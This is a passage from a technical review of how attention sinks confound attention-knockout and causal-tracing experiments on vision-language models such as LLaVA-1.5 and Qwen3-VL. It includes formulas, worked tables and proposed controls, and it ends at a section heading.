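| Test-time register in OpenCLIP | Higher mean IoU, lower pixel accuracy | None |
| Test-time register in DINOv2 Large | Slightly higher mean IoU | None |
| Trained registers in DINOv2 Large | Mixed scores | Evidence against, from Lappe and Giese |
| Test-time register in LLaVA-Llama-3-8B's encoder | Example images only | None |
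| Key edit in the four models with strong sinks | Top token more often on the object, better crops | Inconclusive pruning test |

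## Attention knockout: how sinks affect tests of image-to-text flow

Attention knockout tests whether a model's answer depends on particular attention connections, which an attention map alone doesn't show. The researcher stops chosen tokens from attending to chosen others, runs the model again and checks whether the answer changes. Tokens exchange information only through attention, so a large change suggests that the blocked route carried information the answer depended on. Sinks complicate the test because blocking a heavily attended token also changes how much every other token contributes.

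### What a knockout does to the weights

Knockout works like the causal mask. Before softmax, it adds a number $M_{ij}$ to the attention score for query token $i$ and key token $j$:

$$\alpha'_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij} + M_{ij}}}{\sum_{m} e^{s_{im} + M_{im}}}, \qquad M_{ij} = \begin{cases} -\infty & \text{if } i \text{ may not attend to } j \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

As in the masking experiments on sinks, blocked tokens get a weight of zero and the other weights grow to compensate. Let $B$ be the set of blocked tokens, $A$ their total weight before the knockout and $o_i$ the head's normal output. The new output is

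$$o'_i = \frac{1}{1 - A}\left(o_i - \sum_{j \in B} \alpha_{ij} v_j\right)$$

The researcher wants to study the effect of the subtraction, which removes whatever the blocked tokens contributed. The factor in front is a side effect that amplifies the contributions of all the other tokens, and it depends only on how much attention the blocked tokens had.

Suppose that in one head, the final token divides its attention as shown in the "Normal" column below. The other columns show the weights after each of four knockouts.

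| Token group | Normal | Whole image blocked | Visual sink blocked | Object blocked | Image except object blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text sink | 0.50 | 0.833 | 0.625 | 0.526 | 0.769 |
| Visual sink | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0.211 | 0 |
| Object | 0.05 | 0 | 0.063 | 0 | 0.077 |
| Other patches | 0.15 | 0 | 0.188 | 0.158 | 0 |
| Other text | 0.10 | 0.167 | 0.125 | 0.105 | 0.154 |
| Amplification | 1 | 1.67 | 1.25 | 1.05 | 1.54 |

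Blocking the whole image removes the object and the other patches, as intended, but also makes the text contribute 67% more. Blocking only the visual sink multiplies every other weight by 1.25. If the sink's value vector is close to zero, the head's output keeps its direction but becomes 25% longer. The head has lost no information, but the model's answer could still change because this head now adds more to the residual stream relative to the other heads.

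Values close to zero are realistic for many sinks, including those of LLaVA-1.5. Su and colleagues report in their survey that sink tokens consistently have much smaller values than other tokens, though Gemma-4's visual sinks are an exception.

The formula gives the change in one head's output but not the effect on the model's answer. A 25% change in a single head may hardly matter, but researchers usually block every head over nine or more layers, so small changes could add up.

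### Two routes from the image to the answer

Image information can reach the final token directly from the visual tokens, or indirectly through question tokens that attended to them. Researchers have mostly used knockout to test which of these routes a model depends on.

Neo and colleagues found evidence for the direct route in LLaVA-1.5. They used 100 photographs with questions about a particular object and blocked the final token's attention to chosen visual tokens. The table shows performance after each knockout, where 1.00 means no effect and 0 means every answer was wrong.

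| Blocked from the final token | Layers 1–10 | Layers 5–14 | Layers 11–20 | Layers 15–24 | Layers 21–31 | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object tokens | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| Object and adjacent tokens | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| All other visual tokens | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.82 |

The object tokens mattered most in layers 15 to 24, so Neo and colleagues conclude that the final token takes in information about the object in those layers. The rest of the image mattered mainly in the first ten layers, which they attribute to the context it provides. They also tested an earlier proposal that the model summarises the image in the last row of visual tokens. Blocking attention from that row to the other visual tokens had no effect.

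Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, found that image information travels mainly through the question. They used six types of question that the models could answer, such as "What was used to make the door, wood or metal?", and blocked one route at a time over windows of nine layers. Their measure is the relative change in the probability of the original answer, from $p_1$ before the knockout to $p_2$ after it:

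$$\frac{p_2 - p_1}{p_1} \times 100$$

In LLaVA-1.5-13B, stopping the final token from attending to the image had little effect. Stopping it from attending to the question lowered the probability by up to about 30%, mostly in the middle layers. Stopping the question tokens from attending to the image had the largest effects. The probability fell by an average of about 60% in the first few layers, and by about 21% around layer 10 for four of the six question types.

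Zhang, Yadav and colleagues then separated the image patches that contained an object from the question from those that did not. The non-object patches accounted for most of the early drop and the object patches for most of the later one. They conclude that the question tokens first receive general information about the image and then details of the relevant objects. Three other LLaVA models gave similar results, although the early flow from non-object patches was weaker in LLaVA-1.5-7B.

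A relative fall in probability may not change the model's answer. If the model gave the right word a probability of 95%, a relative fall of 30% would leave it at about 67%, and it would still be the most likely word. These percentages are therefore not comparable with losses in accuracy.

Stopping the final token from attending to itself doesn't remove the information at that position, because the residual stream carries a token's state forward without any attention. So although this knockout hardly changed the answer, the result doesn't support the researchers' inference that the position held no crucial information of its own.

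*What's in the Image?* (Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel, 2024) tested longer answers by asking InternVL2-76B, a much larger model, to describe 80 COCO photographs. A language model then compared the objects in each description produced under knockout with those in the original description. The F1 score combines the share of original objects still named with the share of named objects that were in the original. This comparison is noisy, so even a harmless knockout scores only about 0.8.

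When the generated words could not attend to the image in any layer, the F1 score was 0.4. The descriptions kept the main objects but lost details. In one example, the model mentioned a black cat in a white sink but left out the faucet and the toothpaste. When the query tokens (the text of the request) could not attend to the image, the score was zero. Kaduri and colleagues conclude that the query tokens store a general description of the image and the generated words retrieve details directly from the visual tokens.

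The score of zero probably overstates how much the model depends on the query tokens. In the examples, the model replied that it could not describe images, which scores zero even if the generated words could still have drawn information from the image. The model may attempt a description only if the query tokens encode that an image is present. Encoding this would be a much smaller role than storing the image's contents.

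*From Senses to Decisions* (2026) found a text-mediated route in Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, which processes sound as well as video. Accuracy fell sharply when the question tokens could not attend to the audio and video in the middle layers, but hardly changed when only the final token was blocked from doing so.

### Rerouting through the text

A model might normally use a route even if it does well with that route blocked. Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, blocked each route in all layers of Qwen3-VL-4B, InternVL3.5-4B and LLaVA-1.5-7B. The models had to name an object, give its position in the image, or give its position relative to another object. The table shows the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, for drawings of simple shapes and for COCO photographs.

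| Task | Model | Accuracy before (%) | Final token cannot attend to image | Question cannot attend to image | Final token cannot attend to question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name a drawn shape | Qwen3-VL-4B | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Name a drawn shape | InternVL3.5-4B | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Name a drawn shape | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 100.0 | −0.5 | −75.5 | −16.5 |
| Locate one object | Qwen3-VL-4B | 55.6 | +2.0 | −17.0 | −0.7 |
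| Locate one object | InternVL3.5-4B | 51.9 | +5.5 | −15.0 | −0.5 |
| Locate one object | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 46.4 | +0.3 | −21.1 | −19.6 |
| Relate two objects | Qwen3-VL-4B | 76.8 | +1.6 | −27.5 | +0.7 |
| Relate two objects | InternVL3.5-4B | 73.9 | −0.7 | −23.4 | −3.4 |
| Relate two objects | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 55.2 | −0.9 | −26.1 | −22.7 |

Blocking the direct route barely reduced accuracy on any of these tasks, and sometimes raised it. But the study's separate patching experiments indicate that the models normally use the direct route to name objects. Salazar and colleagues conclude that the models fall back on the text when the direct route is unavailable. A knockout that does little harm therefore shows only that a model doesn't need the blocked route, which it may still normally use.

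Some of this rerouting may follow automatically from softmax. In the worked example, blocking the image raises the attention weight on the ordinary text from 0.10 to 0.167. If the text already contains the answer, the final token receives more of that information without any learned backup mechanism. This is an inference from the formula, and it cannot explain how the image information entered the text.

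Neo and colleagues found that performance fell by a third when the final token could not attend to the object and its neighbours. Salazar and colleagues asked the same kind of questions about 146 COCO photographs and blocked the final token of Qwen3-VL-4B from attending to the whole image, yet accuracy rose by 1.4 points, or two photographs. The two studies used different models, and they also left different information available to the final token. When only the object and its neighbours are blocked, the final token can still attend to the remaining patches, which may suggest a wrong answer. Blocking the whole image also removes those patches, so they can't compete with the information in the text tokens.

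*Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?* (2026) provides some evidence that competition between sources matters. When the video was misleading, blocking attention from the generated words to the video improved the model's understanding of the audio, especially in deeper layers. Blocking one source can therefore increase the influence of another by removing misleading content, amplifying the other source, or both.

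### Special tokens as an unblocked route

Salazar and colleagues included only visual patches and ordinary words in their knockouts, leaving out special tokens such as the markers around the image and the template tokens that show whose turn it is in the conversation. A special token after the question can attend to both the image and the question, and the final token can attend to that special token, so this route stays open under all three knockouts.

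Blocking the final token from attending to the question lowered Qwen3-VL-4B's score on the combined photograph datasets by at most 1.6 points. This was true even for relations, where blocking the question from attending to the image lowered the score by 34.9 points. Salazar and colleagues suggest that information may have reached the final token through special tokens, or that the model may have switched to the direct route, but they leave the choice between these explanations to future work. Blocking the final token from attending to the question lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's score on COCO photographs by about 20 points, so neither alternative fully replaced the route through the question there.

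Blocking every special token would confound the test, because the text sink is often one of them. In the worked example, the text sink has half of the attention, so blocking it would double every other weight. The text sink is also unlikely to be the missing route, because the causal mask prevents it from receiving image information if it comes before the image. A better test would block only the special tokens after the image and leave the text sink unblocked.

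The text sink also affects how attention measurements should be interpreted. Kaduri and colleagues found that, beyond the first few layers, over 60% of the generated words' attention went to the query tokens, which made up less than 5% of all tokens. When they later had the model answer questions from the query tokens alone, they used 60 tokens, far more than the words "describe the image" require. The query tokens therefore probably include template or system text, and possibly the text sink. If so, much of the 60% could be idle attention. The knockouts are better evidence that the query tokens hold information about the image.

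### Amplification mistaken for lost information

Two of the results above are especially open to the amplification problem. Neo and colleagues found that blocking the patches outside the relevant object did the most harm in the early layers, and so did Zhang, Yadav and colleagues. Kaduri and colleagues found that in InternVL2-76B, the share of attention going from generated words to the image is highest in roughly the first five layers. If the same is true of question tokens in LLaVA-1.5, a knockout in those layers frees the most attention and causes the most amplification. For a head with 80% of its attention on the image, blocking the whole image would multiply the remaining attention weights by five. Part of the harm in the early layers could then come from distorted text processing rather than missing image information.

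This explanation is an inference, and another experiment counts against it. Kaduri and colleagues blocked both the query tokens and the generated words from attending to the image in every layer except 20 to 40. The descriptions still scored between 0.75 and 0.81, close to the maximum, even though the knockout covered the early layers, where amplification should have been strong. Large amplification is therefore not always damaging, though the 76-billion-parameter model they tested may tolerate it better than LLaVA-1.5 does.

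LLaVA-1.5-7B's result on drawn shapes is more suspicious. When its question tokens could not attend to the image, its accuracy fell from 100% to 24.5%, the same as its score with no image. Yet the final token could still attend to every visual token, and patching had indicated that the model uses this route to name shapes. The same knockout did not reduce the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-4B or InternVL3.5-4B. LLaVA's result fits two explanations. Its question tokens may need to take in part of the image before the final token can retrieve the right information, or 32 layers of altered attention may have left the question tokens in a state that the rest of the model could not use.

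Setting the blocked tokens' values to zero, without changing any attention weight, would help separate them. The head's output would then be

$$o''_i = o_i - \sum_{j \in B} \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

Zeroing the values subtracts the blocked tokens' contribution without amplifying the rest. For a visual sink with a value near zero, the output would barely change instead of growing by 25%. If accuracy fell after an ordinary knockout but not after zeroing the values, amplification would be the likely cause.

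The opposite intervention keeps the blocked tokens' contributions and amplifies the rest:

$$o'''_i = \sum_{j \in B} \alpha_{ij} v_j + \frac{1}{1 - A} \sum_{j \notin B} \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

Amplification alone could explain the damage, without any missing information, if this did as much damage as the knockout, but not if it did none.

Zeroing the values could itself cause damage, as zeroing registers did, because later layers may depend on a constant vector from some sinks. Replacing each blocked value with its average over many images would preserve the constant and remove only image-specific information. The keys would have to stay unchanged to keep the attention weights in the edited layer fixed.

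A more specific prediction can also reduce the ambiguity. *How Vision Becomes Language* (2026) blocks all attention from the question to the image in the 32 layers of LLaVA-1.6-7B, and predicts in advance that visual information will remain in the image instead of moving into the text. General damage to the model could easily lower accuracy but is less likely to produce this particular effect.

### Sets of highly attended tokens

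Researchers sometimes choose which tokens to keep or block by how much attention the tokens receive. Kaduri and colleagues built a "compressed context" from the query tokens and the most attended visual tokens in each layer. They then asked InternVL2-76B new questions using only this context. The table shows average accuracy on ten kinds of yes/no questions from MME.

| Context | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
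| Full image | 84.8 |
| Query tokens and top 5% of visual tokens | 81.5 |
| Query tokens and top 2% of visual tokens | 77.2 |
| Top 2% of visual tokens | 62.4 |
| Query tokens | 61.0 |

The compressed context works well, but its performance does not show which of the selected tokens are useful. Kaduri and colleagues saw that attention in the early and late layers concentrates on a few positions with no obvious meaning, as expected from sinks. In LLaVA-1.5, the top 2% would be about 12 visual tokens, and the model has roughly ten sinks, so sinks could fill almost the whole set. At 5%, or 29 tokens, they could fill about a third of it. In InternVL2-76B, the share of selected tokens that are sinks depends on how many sinks the model has and could differ between layers.

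If the selected tokens were almost all idle sinks in every layer, blocking them would have little effect, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the model needs hardly any visual detail. A larger set can mislead in the other direction. Blocking the 10% of LLaVA-1.5's visual tokens that received the most attention more than halved its TextVQA score, most likely because that set also contained the image patches showing the text.

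To separate the effect of sinks from that of other highly attended tokens, a researcher can identify the sinks and run two knockouts, one that blocks only the sinks and one that blocks only the other highly attended tokens. Detectors of massive activations miss decoder sinks in the first layers, so the researcher has to find the sinks in an ordinary run, then block the same positions from the first layer onward in a new run. In the closest existing experiment, Kang and colleagues stopped text tokens from attending to LLaVA-1.5-7B's visual sinks and found little effect. None of the main knockouts in the four studies of image-to-text flow separates sinks from other visual tokens.

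### Why random tokens are a weak control

A common control blocks the same number of randomly chosen visual tokens. Sinks are rare, so this control usually misses them. If 10 of 576 visual tokens are sinks, a random set of 10 contains no sinks about 84% of the time.

Blocking random tokens also frees much less attention than blocking a sink. In the worked example, suppose the "other patches" are 550 tokens that share a weight of 0.15 equally. Ten of them have a combined weight of about 0.003, so blocking them amplifies the remaining weights by only 0.3%, compared with 25% for the visual sink. If blocking the sink changes the answer and blocking ten random tokens does not, the difference could come from the sink's content or from the amplification.

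Kang and colleagues, by contrast, found that knocking out random tokens did more harm than knocking out the same number of sinks. Amplification probably doesn't explain this. On Luo and colleagues' averages, eight decoder sinks hold about 10% of the attention to the image and eight ordinary tokens hold about 1.2%, so knocking out the random tokens should have caused less amplification.

A fairer control would block enough ordinary tokens to free as much attention as blocking the sinks does. On the same averages, this would require about 66 ordinary tokens, more than a tenth of the image. These tokens would contain far more detail than eight sinks usually do, so the control would tend to exaggerate the harm from lost information. The comparison would therefore be most convincing if blocking the sinks still did more harm than blocking the ordinary tokens.

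Researchers can use the formula to design a control that removes no image information. They leave the visual sink in place, subtract its attention weight from the text sink's, and let the remaining weights grow. In the worked example, this means subtracting 0.20 from the text sink's 0.50.

| Token group | Normal | Visual sink blocked | Same amount taken from text sink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text sink | 0.50 | 0.625 | 0.375 |
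| Visual sink | 0.20 | 0 | 0.250 |
| Object | 0.05 | 0.063 | 0.063 |
| Other patches | 0.15 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Other text | 0.10 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

After both interventions, the object, the other patches and the ordinary text have the same attention weights, and only the weights on the sinks differ. If both sinks have value vectors near zero, the head's output is also the same, and the answer should be too. If the answers differ, at least one of the sinks contributes to the output. The control works only in heads where the text sink has enough attention weight to remove.

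### Where the freed attention goes

If a sink becomes unavailable, another token can take its place. When Fan and colleagues deleted LLaVA-1.5-7B's decoder sinks, text sinks replaced them, which the team says is why benchmark scores stayed the same. A knockout that leaves scores unchanged may therefore show only that one sink can replace another.

Softmax alone would produce some of this shift, since the text sink usually has the largest remaining weight. A substitute sink in a stronger sense would be a token that was unimportant before and now attracts attention because its key or the queries changed. Fan and colleagues' observation doesn't distinguish between these cases, but comparing the weights before and after the deletion would, since softmax alone preserves the ratios between the remaining tokens' weights in the first affected layer.

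New visual sinks cannot form when a knockout blocks only attention from text tokens after the image. Visual tokens never attend to these text tokens, so the visual tokens' hidden states and keys do not change. Any token that replaces a blocked sink must be an existing sink, a text token after the image, or a visual token whose key matches the altered queries of later layers. In CLIP, every patch can attend to every other, so dormant patches could change and become sinks when Lu and colleagues blocked the active ones. Deleting a visual token from the decoder's input can also change the visual tokens that follow it.

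Zhang, Martin and colleagues measured freed attention most completely, using their key edit, which is slightly weaker than a knockout because the edited tokens can still receive ordinary amounts of attention. In the four full-attention models with strong visual sinks, the text sink gained attention, while attention to the object in the question stayed about the same. The edit hardly changed the predicted probabilities of the next word, with a KL divergence between 0.001 and 0.004, where zero means no change.

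The researchers also forced the freed attention onto the image instead. Attention to the object rose by up to 2.6 times, but accuracy did not improve, and the model's output changed more than after the key edit. The effect of removing the same sink from the same model therefore depends on where its attention goes.

The formula predicts that all remaining weights grow by the same factor within each head and query, but averages across heads and queries can change unevenly. In InternVL3.5-8B, the text sink's average share rose by almost half, from 0.44 to 0.65, while attention to the object stayed steady. This could happen if visual sinks are strongest in idle heads that hardly attend to the object. Removing these sinks would then amplify the remaining weights mainly in heads with little content to amplify, which would also explain why the answers changed so little.

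On this account, blocking only the sinks is safer than blocking the whole image, because a whole-image knockout also frees attention in the heads that read the image. Reporting how much attention each head freed and which tokens received it would show whether this is true. An average over heads can hide both the amplification and the substitute.

### Testing the early drop

These controls matter most for the claim that question tokens first receive a general impression of the image. Zhang, Yadav and colleagues based this claim on the patches outside the relevant objects, which probably include nearly all of the visual sinks, since sinks lie mostly on background. Luo and colleagues found that CLIP's sinks hold information about the whole image, so the sinks could plausibly supply the general impression. But the patches outside the relevant objects also include hundreds of ordinary ones that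 show the rest of the scene.

Splitting the group would distinguish these possibilities. If encoder sinks supply the impression, blocking them alone should reproduce much of the roughly 60% drop, and so should replacing their values with averages. If ordinary patches supply it, blocking those patches should be enough to cause the drop even when the sinks remain available. If the drop comes from amplification, it should mostly disappear when the researcher zeroes the values without changing the weights.

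Masking or deleting the sinks hardly changed the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B, so they are unlikely to account for most of the drop by themselves. But the drop of about 60% is in the probability of the answer, not accuracy, and comes from the 13B model. A fair comparison would require measuring that probability in LLaVA-1.5-13B after knocking out only the sinks in the first layers.

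## Causal tracing: how sinks affect corrupting and restoring activations

Unlike attention knockout, which removes information from a working model, causal tracing corrupts the input so that the model loses the right answer, then restores some of the original activations to see how much of the answer returns. Sinks can distort both steps. Corrupting the image may leave some sinks almost intact and move or destroy others, and restoring a sink may help the model for reasons unrelated to the image's content.

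### The three runs

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed causal tracing to find where the language model GPT-2 XL recalls facts. Given the text "The Space Needle is in downtown", the model should continue with "Seattle". The method runs it three times:

1. **Clean run:** process the text normally and save every hidden state.
2. **Corrupted run:** add random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", which makes "Seattle" much less likely.
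3. **Restored run:** repeat the corrupted run, but replace the hidden state of token $i$ at layer $\ell$ with its saved clean version, then let the later layers continue as usual.

If $P$ is the probability of the correct word in each run, the total effect of the corruption and the indirect effect of one hidden state are

$$\mathrm{TE} = P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}, \qquad \mathrm{IE}_{i,\ell} = P_{\text{restored}(i,\ell)} - P_{\text{corrupted}}$$

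Across 1,000 facts, the average total effect was 18.6 percentage points. Restoring only the hidden state of the subject's last token at layer 15 recovered 8.7 points on average. At the same token, restoring the MLP outputs of about ten neighbouring layers recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Meng and colleagues therefore proposed that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts.

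The noise had three times the standard deviation of the model's token embeddings. Reducing it to one standard deviation made the total effect too small to trace. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) warns that noise even slightly weaker than three standard deviations can let the model produce the right word. An alternative is to replace the subject with a different one, which keeps the corrupted input as ordinary text. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) uses both this method and noise.

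### Adding noise to the image

Palit, Pandey and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Vision-Language Mechanistic Interpretability*, adapted the method to BLIP. In this vision-language model, question tokens draw on the image through separate cross-attention layers instead of sharing one sequence with visual tokens. Palit and colleagues multiplied all 577 image embeddings (apparently 576 patches and [CLS]) by random noise with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 5. They then restored one text token at one layer and measured how much of the lost probability returned:

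$$\Gamma_{i,\ell} = \frac{P_{\text{restored}(i,\ell)} - P_{\text{corrupted}}}{P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

A value of 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery. On 200 questions about colour, restoring activations had a large effect only in the last of the question encoder's 12 layers and the last three layers of the answer decoder. Palit and colleagues suggest that BLIP may not need the image until the final layers, or that the final layers may override earlier ones. A simpler explanation is that a restored token attends to the corrupted image again in every later layer, which could undo an early restoration.

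In *Understanding Information Storage and Transfer in Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Basu, Grayson and colleagues (2024) added noise to all 576 of LLaVA's visual tokens and to the words in the question that referred to the image. Restoring activations never brought the answer back, even when they restored ten layers at a time. They attribute this to the amount of noise, since tracing in language models usually corrupts fewer than five tokens.

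Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) still used noise in *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*. They added it to all visual tokens in five models, at three times the tokens' standard deviation, which reduced accuracy to chance. They then restored one layer's attention step or MLP at a time and measured how much the gap between the correct and incorrect answers' scores changed. Every model had components that supported correct answers, mostly in the middle and late layers, and others that were more active when the model reported an object that wasn't there.

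### Changing the question instead

Basu and colleagues corrupted the question instead of the image. For a photograph of the Space Needle and the question "Which city is this building located in?", they replaced "this building" with "Taj Mahal", so that the model no longer needed the image. They then restored the outputs of MLPs and attention layers and measured the indirect effect on the original answer, "Seattle".

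In LLaVA-7B, the strongest effects were in the MLPs of layers 1 to 4, at the words that referred to the image. In the text-only model with the same language backbone, the strongest effects were in layers 4 to 7. Basu and colleagues conclude that multimodal models retrieve facts earlier. But the corrupted run has different words at those positions, so part of the early effect could come from restoring the meaning of "this building" instead of retrieving a fact about it.

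Visual sinks can hardly distort this design, which keeps the image fixed. When the image comes before the question, every visual token has the same hidden states in the clean and corrupted runs, so restoring one changes nothing and the method cannot measure what any visual token contributes. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) also keeps the image fixed, for example a strawberry coloured blue. It swaps activations at the last token between a run where the model answers from the image and one where it answers from prior knowledge.

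### Swapping the photograph

Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2024), in *What Do VLMs NOTICE?*, replaced noise with semantic image pairs, two photographs that differ in one property. One pair shows a puppy on grass and a goat on grass, and the question offers both animals as options. They restored the outputs of MLPs, attention layers and individual heads at text tokens in BLIP and LLaVA-1.5-7B, then measured the probability of the correct answer and the gap between the scores of the two options.

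Golovanevsky and colleagues found that early and middle MLPs mattered when they corrupted inputs with image pairs, but only the last MLP layer mattered when they used noise. Pairs they made by editing photographs with an image generator gave much the same result as pairs of real photographs. They conclude that noise is unreliable, partly because the image-pair results agree better with experiments that swap words. There is no independent record of which layers the models use, but the comparison shows that the type of corruption can change the conclusion.

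Golovanevsky and colleagues also identified seven heads in LLaVA that had large effects in every task, under both image and text corruption. In the attention maps, these heads attended less to bright outlier patches than the average head did and spread their attention evenly over the other patches. The researchers call this "outlier suppression" and conclude that these heads, unlike one BLIP head, do not link words to image regions.

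The tracing results show that the heads matter, but the explanation of why they matter comes from inspecting their attention maps. Low attention to sinks could simply mean that a head is not idle. Kang and colleagues similarly found that LLaVA's answers depended most on heads that gave enough attention to ordinary visual tokens.

Salazar and colleagues used image pairs to find out whether a model reads the answer from visual tokens or from question tokens. Both images in a pair had the same question but different answers, and the model had to answer both correctly. The researchers replaced the hidden states of all the visual tokens, all the question tokens or the final token in the first image's run with those from the second image's run. They then measured how far the answer moved toward the second image's answer, using the same normalised measure as Palit and colleagues.

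Replacing the question tokens in every layer of Qwen3-VL-4B meant that the visual tokens and the question tokens contained information about different images. The table shows the percentage of answers that matched the image represented in the question tokens.

| Task | Drawn shapes | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Name an object | 0.0 | 3.3 |
| Locate one object | 0.0 | 89.9 |
| Relate two objects | 98.0 | 91.4 |

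The model normally used the visual tokens to identify an object but the question tokens to determine its relation to another object. Patching one layer at a time showed that information about relations moved from the visual tokens to the question tokens in the middle layers, then to the final token. The route also depended on the prompt, since an object's identity could be recovered from the question tokens too when the prompt listed the possible answers.

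Salazar and colleagues then replaced the image with random pixels and restored the question tokens' activations in every layer from the run with the original image. For photographs the model had originally answered correctly, it still named 81.9% of objects and got 94.9% of relations and 95.8% of locations right. The question tokens therefore contain enough information to name an object, although the model hardly uses them for this when the visual tokens are intact. Salazar and colleagues warn that corrupting the image can make the model use a fallback route instead of its usual one.

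The choice of corruption also mattered here. Accuracy at naming objects was 91.7% with a plain black or white image, almost ten points higher than with random pixels. Random pixels apparently interfere with the answer as well as removing the original image. They might do so by adding misleading content or by changing the sinks, but the experiment did not record where the sinks were.

### Noise can spare high-norm tokens

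Noise that suits the average visual token may be too weak for one with a very high norm. Suppose the noise vector is three times as long as a typical visual token, as it would be if the noise has three times the tokens' standard deviation and their entries average about zero. In thousands of dimensions, random noise is nearly perpendicular to any given token. If a token is $r$ times as long as a typical one, the cosine similarity between its clean and noisy versions is about

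$$\frac{r}{\sqrt{r^2 + 9}}$$

| Norm relative to a typical token | Similarity after noise |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.96 |

Corruption that made ordinary tokens unrecognisable would barely change the direction of a token with ten times the typical norm, as in the largest DINOv2 model. Restoring that token would change little, because the corrupted run would still contain most of its original activation, so the trace would underestimate its importance.

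Decoder sinks should behave differently. In LLaVA-1.5, they enter the decoder with ordinary norms, so the noise affects them at full strength. If the noise hides the shared pattern that seems to trigger their massive activations, those activations may never form. The noise could therefore remove the decoder sinks while leaving the encoder sinks in place in the same run.

No one seems to have tested either prediction directly. The noise that Liu, Zhong and colleagues added reduced accuracy to chance, so any sinks that survived it were not enough for the model to determine whether an object was present. A researcher could test the predictions by comparing sinks and ordinary tokens before and after adding the noise, and counting the sinks in both runs.

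Palit and colleagues multiply each embedding by noise, so a high norm doesn't protect a token from corruption, but this creates a different problem. If one entry dominates a vector, a single random number largely determines how the vector changes. With a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 5, that number is negative 42% of the time and at least doubles the entry's size about 70% of the time. A sink could reverse direction in one run and become much stronger in the next, and averaging over ten runs would hide this.

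### Sinks that move between images

Semantic pairs avoid noise, but the second photograph's sinks may be in different places. Golovanevsky and colleagues allow some variation in the background because image encoders can recognise objects in many settings. This is reasonable for recognition, but sinks are often in the background, so they could move even if the model recognises both objects equally well.

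Salazar and colleagues made some of their pairs by mirroring photographs. Suppose the clean photograph shows a boat on the left, with its mast in row 3, column 5 of a 24 by 24 grid, and a sink has formed on plain sky in row 3, column 20. Counting along the rows, the mast is at position 53 and the sky at position 68. Mirroring swaps the two, so if the sink follows the sky, it moves to position 53.

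The corrupted run uses the mirrored photograph. In one head, the final token's attention is 0.50 on the text sink, 0.20 on the visual sink and 0.30 on everything else. The table shows the effect of restoring the clean hidden state for each position restored. It assumes that a restored sink receives as much attention as the existing one and that the mast patch receives almost none.

| Position restored | Change in the mirrored run | Visual sinks | Attention to everything else |
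|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1 | 0.30 |
| 68 | A sink replaces the mast | 2 | 0.25 |
| 53 | The mast replaces the sink | 0 | 0.375 |
| Both | The sink and the mast trade places | 1 | 0.30 |

Restoring position 53 puts the mast back on the left, which supports the clean answer. It also removes the only visual sink, so every other token's attention weight grows by 25%. Most of those tokens still come from the mirrored photograph and support the opposite answer. The measured effect combines both changes, but the researcher would wrongly attribute all of it to the mast.

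This is also a prediction, because none of these tracing studies appears to report sink positions for both images in a pair. Sinks do not always follow the background. For example, the corner sinks in the blog post's DINOv2 model would probably stay in place when the photograph is mirrored. This problem mostly doesn't affect Salazar and colleagues' results, because they replaced all the visual tokens together, including every sink.

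*V-SEAM* (2025) reduces the risk in another way. It edits only an object, attribute or relation in the photograph and restores only the corrupted token positions. An edit could still create or remove a sink in the edited region. It could also do so elsewhere, because every patch in the encoder can attend to the edited patches.

To control for this, researchers can record encoder and decoder sinks at every layer in both runs. They can then keep only pairs whose sinks stay in place, or restore the old and new sink positions together. *Mind the Spike* (2026) separates massive activations that form inside the decoder from those already present at its input. It also measures massive activations and attention independently, which would identify tokens that have one without the other.

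### Restored attention without restored content

If the corruption destroys a sink, heads that normally attend to it may attend to damaged tokens instead. Restoring the sink would return their attention to it, so they would again add little to the output. The probability of the correct answer could then rise even if the sink contains nothing about the image, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that the sink stores the answer.

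In the closest existing test, Jiang and colleagues zeroed the register neurons in OpenCLIP's image encoder, then recovered all the lost accuracy with a key and value that were the same for every image. A causal trace that restored the original high-norm token could have produced the same recovery and been misread as evidence that the token stores image information.

The effect is probably smaller in a decoder. The text sink usually comes before the image, so corrupting the image leaves the sink intact, and idle heads can still attend to it. This fits the key edit by Zhang and colleagues, which hardly changed the answers. Gemma-4 could be an exception, because a long image can leave its text sink too far back to attend to. No tracing study seems to have measured the effect directly in a decoder.

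To separate attention from content, a researcher could restore the sink twice, once with its clean hidden state and once with the average hidden state of sinks from many other images. The indirect effect then has two parts:

$$\mathrm{IE} = \underbrace{P_{\text{average sink}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}}_{\text{having a sink}} + \underbrace{P_{\text{clean sink}} - P_{\text{average sink}}}_{\text{content of this sink}}$$

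Suppose, for example, that the correct answer has a probability of 10% in the corrupted run, 24% with an average sink and 26% with the clean sink. An ordinary trace would show an effect of 16 percentage points, but only 2 of them would depend on this particular image.

Semantic pairs also reduce the problem, because both images should produce working sinks, but they can only reveal what differs between the two runs. *How to use and interpret activation patching* gives the example of replacing Angela Merkel with Joe Biden, which would not reveal components that respond to any political leader. Similarly, patching a sink that functions the same way in both photographs would have no measurable effect, even if the model depended on that sink.

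### A few extreme tokens among hundreds

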